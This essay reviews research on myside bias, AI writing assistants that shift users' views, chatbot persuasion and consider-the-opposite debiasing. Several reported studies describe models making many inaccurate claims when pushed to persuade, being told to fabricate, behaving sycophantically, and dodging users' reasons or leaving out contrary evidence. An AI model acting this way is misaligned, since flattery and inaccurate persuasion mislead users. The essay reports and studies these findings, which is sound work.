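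The exaggeration is also hard to remove. In a further experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference (6.2 points of added extremity, compared with 7.4 without the instruction). The researchers then had the model write several versions and used a separate program, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but the share of people who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen versions also lost some of the clarity and confidence that people had liked. The writers had said earlier that they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, so a developer who relied on their choice of paragraph would misjudge what they wanted.

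Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on the question. The apparent conflict with Röttger and colleagues' findings may come from the difference in tasks. The British writers had to state a position, and the models wrote from it, whereas someone who gives a chatbot only the essay question hasn't told it which side to take and may get an even-handed answer.

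Self-selection could also explain the result. People chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Only 27 people were in the heavy-use group. The result is a reminder that assistants don't always make writing more one-sided, but it is weak evidence about how they affect any particular person.

### Counting arguments on both sides

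Unlike the studies above, Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments for and against in each text, which is how Perkins measured myside bias. Their experiment concerned a polluting company's settlement offer to a town. Participants read seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a trade union resolution supporting the deal and a pamphlet opposing it. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot (GPT-4o) for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

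A language model checked each essay against a fixed list of valid arguments that could be drawn from the documents. One of the researchers scored 100 of the essays by hand and agreed with the model 94.7% of the time on whether an argument was present. Among people given 30 minutes, the myside score (the gap between the numbers of arguments for and against the settlement) averaged 4.41 without a chatbot, 3.79 with early access, 3.42 with late access and 3.34 with continuous access. The scores for late and continuous access were significantly lower than the score without a chatbot.

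This kind of score grows with the length of the essay. An essay with six arguments for its side and none against scores 6, and one with three for and none against scores 3, although both are completely one-sided. The table therefore adds two columns that are not in the paper. One divides the average score by the average number of arguments, so that 0 means an even split and 1 means no arguments for the other side. The other gives the average number of arguments on whichever side had fewer. This is half the difference between the average number of arguments and the average score, assuming that every argument counted for one side or the other.

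| Time | Chatbot access | Arguments | Myside score | Score ÷ arguments | Arguments on the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 30 minutes | Early | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 30 minutes | Continuous | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 30 minutes | Late | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 10 minutes | None | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 10 minutes | Early | 3.72 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
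| 10 minutes | Continuous | 3.26 | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes | Late | 2.58 | 2.03 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The division changes the ranking. Late and continuous access had almost the same myside score, but people with continuous access gave fewer arguments, so their essays were more one-sided relative to length. By this measure, early access hardly differs from no access. Zhi and colleagues likewise suggest that the lower scores with early and continuous access reflect fewer arguments rather than more balanced reasoning. These are ratios of group averages, so we can't test whether the differences between them are statistically significant without the individual essays.

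The same correction weakens another of the paper's suggestions, that long independent thinking can entrench one-sided reasoning. Without a chatbot, the myside score was 1.92 points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, but the ratio rose only from 0.82 to 0.86. People with the 20 extra minutes gave about two more arguments for the side they favoured and almost no more for the other.

When people had 10 minutes, the chatbot made no real difference to the balance of their arguments, regardless of when they could use it. All four groups averaged about 0.3 arguments on the weaker side. Early access helped people find more arguments, but nearly all of the extra ones supported the side that was already ahead.

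Even the late-access group, which was the most balanced, was fairly one-sided. Its ratio of 0.65 means that about 83% of the arguments were on one side, compared with about 93% in the group without a chatbot. The share was also about 83% in the essays Perkins's high-school students wrote before anyone had prompted them, though the scoring methods differ too much for a close comparison.

Much of the improvement with late access came from a few people. The researchers compared each final essay with its draft from just before the chatbot became available. Of the 48 people in the group, 15 became more balanced. Eight of these had started with only arguments against the settlement, and added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. That averages 0.37 arguments per person across the whole group, or about two thirds of the gap between late access and no access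 in the last column of the table. One of the 15 had simply asked whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the final essay included the financial relief that the settlement would bring.

When people had 30 minutes, those with continuous access to the chatbot saw more valid arguments in its replies than those with late access (an average of 6.73, compared with 3.65), but their essays contained fewer arguments. With continuous access, the extra 20 minutes added an average of only 0.07 arguments that the chatbot had not already supplied, compared with 1.80 for late access and 2.10 for people without a chatbot. People with continuous access also opened fewer documents while writing than people who worked alone, and remembered less of what the documents contained. This resembles what the autocomplete users described, in that people search less for themselves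 once they have something on the screen to evaluate.

People given late access to the chatbot had time to form a view first, and this could easily have gone wrong. They most often used it for reassurance about arguments they had already made (31.3%), ahead of asking for pros and cons (20.8%). But the chatbot was working from documents on both sides, and the people using it had no stake in the town and had first heard of the settlement half an hour earlier. In contrast, the bus user who asks an assistant to strengthen a finished letter already has an opinion, and the assistant has only the letter to work from.

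## What happens when a chatbot argues against the user

Suppose the assistant had told the bus user that free travel might mean fewer buses, or that many of the new passengers would otherwise have walked. These arguments would help only if people consider opposing arguments from a machine. They might not, since people tend to judge evidence against their view more harshly than evidence for it (biased assimilation). It is also easier to close a chat window than to walk away from a colleague.

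Several large experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's minds. They mostly can, although the researchers nearly always told the chatbot which position to argue for.

### Political issues and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position on it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still get their fixed fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

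On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with that position beforehand. Some of this difference is probably because people who already agreed had less room to move, but opponents clearly didn't just dismiss the argument. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but Hackenburg and colleagues describe the earlier studies that disagree with theirs as smaller. The advantage may not come from the back-and-forth itself, because a nine-minute conversation has room for far more material than 200 words. Either way, a short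 list of objections at the end of a reply would probably have less effect than these conversations did.

Opinions about candidates moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

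A chatbot can also be at least as strong an opponent as the sceptical colleague. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Many facts, and some false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues tested what made the models persuasive by randomly giving each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to information the model had about the person added only 0.43 points.

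Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that chatbots influenced opinions mainly through the facts they provided. But the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and a model that gives more facts may also give longer or better answers. The average correlation between claims and persuasion across the strategies was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The evidence that the number of facts matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence that facts matter at all.

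The drawback was accuracy. A language model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinions 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed. The model would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

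The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, told Science News. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

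This is a reason not to tell an assistant that argues back to be as persuasive as possible. The bus user needs to know the main objections, and three accurate ones would help more than 22 claims, six of them wrong.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Political opinions often depend on values, which facts can't settle. Conspiracy beliefs concern matters of fact, but many psychologists have thought them nearly immune to evidence because they satisfy a need for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had not heard good enough counterarguments. Someone who has read widely about a conspiracy can often out-argue a sceptic, and a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them.

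In one experiment, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The model, which had been given their evidence, then tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

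In the first experiment, with 774 participants, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the model than in the control group. Of those who argued with the model, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect did not decline significantly after ten days or two months. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview.

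A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. So a chatbot can be both accurate and persuasive, at least when the evidence supports its position. The political models had to defend whatever position the researchers assigned, and there may sometimes have been too few sound facts to support it.

Two later studies used much the same method. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) studied 506 people with a conspiracy belief and 449 with another belief that experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In both studies, the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and led others to think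 they were talking to a person.

| Experiment | Beliefs | Fall in belief, out of 100 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first | Any conspiracy | 16.8 | Control group |
| Costello and colleagues, second | Any conspiracy | 12.3 | Control group |
| Costello and colleagues, less attentive sample | Any conspiracy | 11.0 | Control group |
| Boissin and colleagues | Any conspiracy | 10 | Rating before the chat |
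| Boissin and colleagues | Other unsupported beliefs | 5 | Rating before the chat |
| Ballot and colleagues, AI label | COVID-19 conspiracy | 7.9 | Control group |
| Ballot and colleagues, human label | COVID-19 conspiracy | 13.8 | Control group |

Later studies also found that belief fell, though mostly by less. The most likely reason Boissin and colleagues found a smaller fall is who took part. They recruited from Lucid, the survey company that supplied the less attentive sample in the original study, and belief fell by almost the same amount in that sample. Their conversations were also one round shorter. They had no control group, but belief in the original control groups fell by only 1% to 3%, so it is unlikely that much of the fall would have happened anyway.

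The studies disagree about whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people think it is human. Boissin and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI" and "expert", and concluded that the arguments persuade people whoever delivers them. In the COVID-19 study, the chatbot was nearly twice as effective when people thought it was human, and they also considered the supposed human more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about the source when their health is at stake, or may have become warier of AI since the earlier study. Their exclusions may also have inflated the difference. They removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label. The excluded people were similar to the rest in beliefs, age and education, but may still have been less trusting.

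### When users suspect the chatbot of bias

If perceived neutrality matters, accusing a chatbot of political bias should make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 had three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view.

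Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Both warnings used only true information, selected according to the reader's party. A third group read a general caution that AI can be biased, and a fourth read nothing.

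Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, the share who abandoned it completely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and both partisan warnings differed significantly from the general caution. Every group had a conversation, so the 1.20 points may include some people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That should affect all four groups about equally, so the comparison between them is sound.

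People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. In Mercier and Sperber's terms, they behaved like demanding listeners, but the model still changed their beliefs by nearly three quarters as much.

By contrast, warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The difference may be that a partisan warning identifies the source as an opponent, which gives people a reason to argue back as well as to be cautious. It may also matter that people in a debate expect to assess the other side's claims, while people writing an essay are busy with their own text.

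This is a problem for an assistant that volunteers objections, because Rathje and colleagues found that people already see disagreeable chatbots as biased. The partisan warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. If an assistant gains a reputation for taking the other side, people could stop using it even while it can still persuade them.

### Arguing against someone while agreeing with them

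A chatbot can also disagree with a user in an agreeable manner. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their own views without talking to a model. In two conditions, the researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions, but not to persuade anyone.

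On an 11-point scale, the model that argued "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and the one that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points in the other. A model with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Both shifts towards "not far enough" were larger among people who had disagreed with that view.

The researchers then had another language model classify each conversation as sycophantic or not, defining sycophancy as reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding or softening any real challenge. It classified about 87% of the conversations with an assigned position as sycophantic, and 98% of those without one. Sycophancy was associated with users feeling that the model agreed with them, enjoying the conversation and finding the model persuasive, but not with how far their opinions moved.

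Only around 40 of the 452 conversations were labelled non-sycophantic, so the study could easily have missed a relationship between sycophancy and opinion change. Opponents moved towards the model's position, so the sycophantic label can't mean that the model offered no challenge. It seems to have mostly reflected politeness and praise. If so, an assistant could soften its disagreement to keep users engaged without making its arguments less persuasive, but establishing that would require an experiment that varied the tone while keeping the arguments the same.

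A chatbot can also be polite without engaging with the user's reasons. When the model argued "too far", it addressed the stated reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it but only 25% of those who didn't. With the rest, it tended to hedge or change the subject. When it argued "not far enough", it addressed the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed. Frantzi and colleagues think the model was less able to defend a position that conflicted with its own tendencies, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". An assistant that gives the bus user two or three objections but changes the subject when the user replies does little to challenge their view.

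### Objections with and without answers

If the assistant keeps arguing for free buses but mentions some objections, research on persuasive messages suggests that the effect depends on how it handles them. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (1999), combined the results of many experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side.

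Messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, except in advertising, where they made little difference. The effects were small on average. One plausible explanation for the difference is that an unanswered objection gives readers a new reason for doubt, while a refutation removes a doubt they already had or would have had later.

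Someone trying to win support for free buses should therefore raise the objections and answer them. The same effect is more worrying when the user is still making up their mind. A chatbot could answer the bus request with ten arguments in favour, with those ten plus three unanswered objections, or with the same ten and three plus an explanation of why each objection is mistaken. If the rebuttals don't count as separate arguments, the two longer replies have the same myside share, 10/13 or 77%. Both also pass Wolfe and Britt's test of mentioning the other side. Yet O'Keefe's results imply that, compared with the ten arguments alone, the reply with rebuttals would leave the user slightly more convinced and the reply with unanswered objections slightly less.

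So an assistant that lists counterarguments and then rebuts them for the user may look balanced while strengthening the user's original view. It might also make a later conversation with the sceptical colleague less persuasive, because the user would already have an answer when the colleague brought up the lost fare money.

A good assistant should point out when an objection rests on a factual mistake, whichever side the user is on. Rebuttals become a problem when the assistant picks objections that are easy to refute, or refutes them to suit the user's views. For example, it might tell supporters of free buses that the loss of fares is manageable and tell opponents that it is serious.

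O'Keefe's result comes from messages that argued a fixed position to readers who had not asked for help defending their own. None of the chatbot experiments above compared replies that answered objections with replies that left them unanswered, so it is still a prediction that the result applies to assistants.

### Users who came for support

The people in these studies had agreed to take part in a paid study, in which the chatbot opposed them or argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Unlike them, the bus user asked a chatbot for reasons to support an existing belief, and could skip the objections, ask again for only the arguments in favour, or switch to another assistant. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues are unsure whether people would sustain long, fact-heavy political conversations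 outside a survey.

The experiments also measured people's final beliefs rather than how one-sided their reasoning was. Someone whose support for free buses falls from 80 to 65 may have understood a serious objection, or may just have deferred to a source that seemed well informed. A very persuasive chatbot could even turn a supporter with ten reasons in favour into an equally one-sided opponent with ten reasons against. Asking people to write down arguments for both sides afterwards, as Perkins did, would distinguish these outcomes.

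Reducing belief in a false conspiracy theory is an improvement, but on a policy question such as free buses, nobody can say in advance whether a well-informed user should change their mind, or in which direction. The same methods work in both directions, and DiGiuseppe and Robison note that malicious actors can use models to promote conspiracy beliefs. A fair test of a remedy would let people ask for support in their own words, randomly vary whether the reply included objections and whether it answered them, and then check how well people could explain the case against their own view.

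## Consider-the-opposite instructions in psychology experiments

A chatbot that argues back has to raise good objections, and the user has to be willing to read them. A simpler remedy is a consider-the-opposite instruction, which tells users to ask themselves how they would judge the matter, or what reasons there would be, if the opposite were true. Psychologists have tested versions of this instruction since the late 1970s, mostly on people making judgements alone. The best-known version developed from an experiment on how people read evidence about the death penalty.

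### How people judge mixed evidence

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, they first read a card giving the result, then a fuller account of the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well each study had been done, how convincing it was, and how it had changed their views, on scales from −8 to 8.

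Supporters of the death penalty found the study that favoured deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other study, while opponents found it 2.2 points less convincing. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more opposed to it.

Details of the method and its critics seem to have given people the means to reject the study they disliked. After seeing only the result in favour of deterrence, opponents of the death penalty said they had moved 0.4 points towards supporting it. After reading the details, they said the study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. Similarly, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them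 weaker as a result.

The lenient and harsh ratings have replicated well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 4.1 points more convincing than the other study, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points more convincing, close to the original gaps. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues.

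The claim that mixed evidence polarises people is much weaker. Guess and Coppock's participants also said their opinions had moved apart, but everyone in the original design read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, opinions moved towards the evidence. Among people with moderate initial attitudes, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. Guess and Coppock add that no replication has found polarisation when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) says that polarisation does occur, though infrequently.

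Polarisation would not prove bias in any case. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarise even when they evaluate the evidence without bias. So the best-supported problem for a remedy to fix is that people apply stricter standards to evidence they dislike.

### Telling people to be fair

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two ways of correcting this bias. In the first experiment, people again evaluated evidence on a social issue. One instruction told them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The other told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

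The invented studies suit this question because the same method can produce either result. In Guess and Coppock's version, one study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, with one state in each pair having the death penalty and the other not. A death penalty supporter who objects that ten pairs is too few, or that the states may differ in other ways, can ask whether they would have made the same objection if the result had favoured the death penalty.

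The second experiment concerned impressions of other people's personalities. Someone trying to find out whether a stranger is outgoing might ask what the stranger would do to liven up a dull party, and the answer will make almost anyone sound outgoing. The researchers got people to consider the opposite through explicit instructions and through materials that made the opposite more noticeable. For example, such materials could describe a typical introvert to someone who is checking for an extravert.

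Lord, Lepper and Preston recruited 150 people for the two experiments. In both, telling participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did. A desire to please the researchers probably doesn't explain this, because the instruction to "be fair and unbiased" states the desired behaviour much more openly and so should have worked better on people who were only trying to please.

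A likely reason for the difference is that people who favour their own side already think they are being fair. Someone who has spotted a real flaw in an unwelcome study has no reason to feel biased, and an instruction to be unbiased doesn't prompt them to look for the same flaw in the study they liked. But general instructions can work when they imply an action. When Wolfe and Britt told students to read until they had a balanced understanding, those arguing for the side they agreed with wrote far fewer one-sided essays.

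The 1984 question would help the bus user judge the ten arguments more strictly, but it wouldn't prompt them to look for arguments on the other side. Suppose one of the ten is that passenger numbers rose in a city that scrapped fares. The user could ask whether they would have found that city a fair comparison if the numbers had fallen. But they could apply the question carefully to all ten arguments without ever thinking about the lost fare money. For that, they need a version that asks for reasons on the other side.

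### Asking for reasons against

In a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and said how likely they were to be right. They were typically overconfident. Writing down a reason why the chosen answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing down a reason why it might be right did not. The second finding suggests that people had already thought of the reasons in favour.

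Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) used the technique against anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number just mentioned. They took a used car to people in the motor trade, mentioned a price and asked for a valuation. Those who first listed arguments against the price were less influenced by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the contrary arguments were additive. This suggests that the arguments shifted the estimate in the opposite direction without weakening the anchor's effect, so the remaining bias depends on the strength of both.

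More recent results on anchoring are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a favourable anchor. Those who considered the opposite gave it lower scores on two of four measures and were less likely to say they would use it again (68% compared with 74%). These effects were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and all would fall just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test.

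The alternative people consider does not have to be the exact opposite. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment that Hirt and Markman published in 1995. Participants reviewed information that showed no link between firefighters' attitude to risk and their success in the job. Some then explained why one kind of link might exist, for example why risk-takers might do worse. Others explained that link and then a second possibility, such as no link at all. Those who explained two possibilities estimated more accurately what the information had shown. In a follow-up, a second explanation helped only if people found it plausible.

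This gives the bus user more options than arguing that buses should not be free. They could consider whether the city should make buses free only for people on low incomes, or spend the same money on more frequent services. Both are plausible alternatives, and a user might take them more seriously than a blunt case against free buses.

In another experiment that Axt and To review, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as an imagined person who tended to disagree with them. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than when the imagined person tended to agree. Averaging makes sense for numbers with a right answer, but there is no equivalent for an opinion on free buses.

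### Why the question might work

The usual explanation is that people know reasons against their view, or could work them out, but don't think of them unless prompted. A belief, a question or a price brings to mind information that fits it. Asking about the opposite prompts people to think of other things they know.

Perkins's interviews support this, since his students could give plenty of arguments for the other side once he pressed them. It is also consistent with Axt and To's conclusion that there is little evidence that paying people reduces biased judgement, whereas money does help with tasks such as exercise, where people know what to do and only need to try harder. A resident offered £50 for a balanced opinion on buses might just spend longer thinking of reasons in favour.

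Axt and To mention two other possible explanations for the instruction's effect. People may simply split the difference between two possibilities, or thinking of an alternative may make them unsure and send them to the middle of the scale. Either would make judgements more moderate even if the contrary reasons were poor. Several of the successful experiments can't rule this out, because moderate answers were also better in them. Overconfident people become more accurate when anything lowers their confidence, and the firefighter information contained no link, so an estimate near the middle was correct. The plausibility result is some evidence against splitting the difference alone, since an implausible alternative should also have pulled people towards the middle.

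If asking people to consider the opposite helps them recall relevant reasons, a user with overwhelming evidence for their view should find little against it and stay confident. If it just makes people more moderate, it would weaken well-founded beliefs as readily as prejudices.

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) applies the retrieval explanation to language models. A model may have learned about counterarguments and conflicting studies but leave them out because the prompt did not call for them. In one example, ChatGPT described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options choose less often or are less satisfied. It presented the supporting evidence but didn't mention that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had put the average effect at "virtually zero". When Hills asked, "Could you be wrong?", it raised the controversy at once. He ran each example more than ten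 times with similar results.

The bus user could ask the assistant the same question after receiving the ten arguments. But each of Hills's demonstrations began with a flawed reply, so they don't show whether a model would defend a sound answer when asked the same question. Models readily go along with what users suggest, so the assistant might produce doubts on request just as it had produced support. Hills did not measure whether users' beliefs changed.

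### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that thinking of more contrary reasons can increase bias. They studied hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome happened, that it was more likely all along. The standard remedy is to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were not told how it ended. The researchers told others that the British had won, or that the Gurkhas had, and asked them for either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won. In the first experiment, the students then estimated the losing side's chances. In the second, they estimated the probability they would have given to the reported winner if they had not known the result. The table shows the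 average probability for the reported winner, calculated for the first experiment as 100% minus the loser's chances.

| Group | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told who won, listed no thoughts | not tested | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for 2 thoughts | 55% | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for 10 thoughts | 76% | 68% |

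The people who tried hardest to imagine another outcome were the most convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. Sanna and colleagues explain that people notice how hard it is to think of reasons, as well as what the reasons are. Students who struggled to find ten ways for the Gurkhas to win apparently concluded that there weren't many. The median difficulty rating on a seven-point scale was 6 for ten thoughts and 3 for two. Few students asked for ten thoughts listed them all, and the average in the first experiment was 6.7.

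The experiments were small, with about 20 people in each group, and the evidence for asking for only two thoughts is weaker than the evidence against asking for ten. In the second experiment, students who listed two thoughts gave the winner a 54% chance, compared with 58% for those who listed none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results may also have a simpler explanation. A person's seventh reason is usually worse than their second, so people who write long lists may be responding to how weak their later reasons look. Two further studies suggest that the feeling of difficulty itself matters. In one, *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) had some people contract their brow muscles, as people do when concentrating hard, while they considered alternative outcomes. The frowning group rated the known outcome as more likely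 than people who had not frowned did.

Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, had people list 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of doing so to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was in the other direction. Someone who thinks they struggled because they know little about football has no reason to conclude from the struggle that the result was inevitable.

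Something similar may explain why four of Perkins's students became more confident after he pressed them for arguments on both sides. But four students are far too few to count as evidence, and they may have found the opposing arguments unconvincing for other reasons.

The backfire applies to instructions that demand a list. The 1984 question about a study with the opposite result doesn't ask for reasons, so people don't have to struggle to produce them. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes another wording, which is to ask how we would know if we were wrong. Brenner and colleagues' jury study demanded even less. Students only had to rate how strong the unseen side's arguments were likely to be, and this still helped. Asking the bus user for the two best objections should therefore be less likely to backfire than asking for ten.

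### When someone else finds the reasons

An assistant can also write the objections itself, producing ten in a few seconds. The user then doesn't feel the difficulty that seems to cause the backfire. The backfire could disappear, so that ten objections raise more doubt than two. It could reverse, if users take the ease of producing the list as a sign that there are many objections. Or it could persist in some form, if a long list is tiring to read or ends with several weak points. None of the experiments above tested machine-written objections, so any answer is a conjecture.

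The closest evidence comes from an experiment that Wänke, Bless and Biller published in 1996, in which some people listed three or seven arguments about using public transport and others only read the lists. People who wrote seven arguments were less swayed than those who wrote three, but the readers showed no such effect. This supports the view that the effect disappears when somebody else comes up with the arguments.

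Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared giving people arguments with having them write their own. They gave 366 people an invented study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then told them it was made up. The analysis covers the 251 who still believed its conclusion.

These people then received one of four treatments. One group wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, after seeing an example. Another read three arguments the researchers had written and was asked to think about them and look for others. A third read an explanation of how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table gives their average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means attitude to risk makes no difference and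 higher scores favour risk-takers.

| Treatment | At the start | After the retraction | After the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own contrary arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read supplied contrary arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Read an explanation of the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Having participants write their own arguments removed about two fifths of the bias that remained after the retraction. Having them read supplied arguments removed all of it and left their opinions slightly below where they had started, though that difference could be chance. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations for writing and 1.36 for reading.

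Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people were unwilling to make the effort of writing arguments, or found it hard. They measured neither, and the researchers' arguments may have been better than the participants' own. Both groups dealt with about three arguments, so the experiment can't show what happens with ten.

The result seems to conflict with the evidence on self-persuasion, in which people are influenced more by arguments they write themselves than by arguments they read. The two findings could both be true if writing helps only when people come up with good arguments, which they can struggle to do for a view they don't hold.

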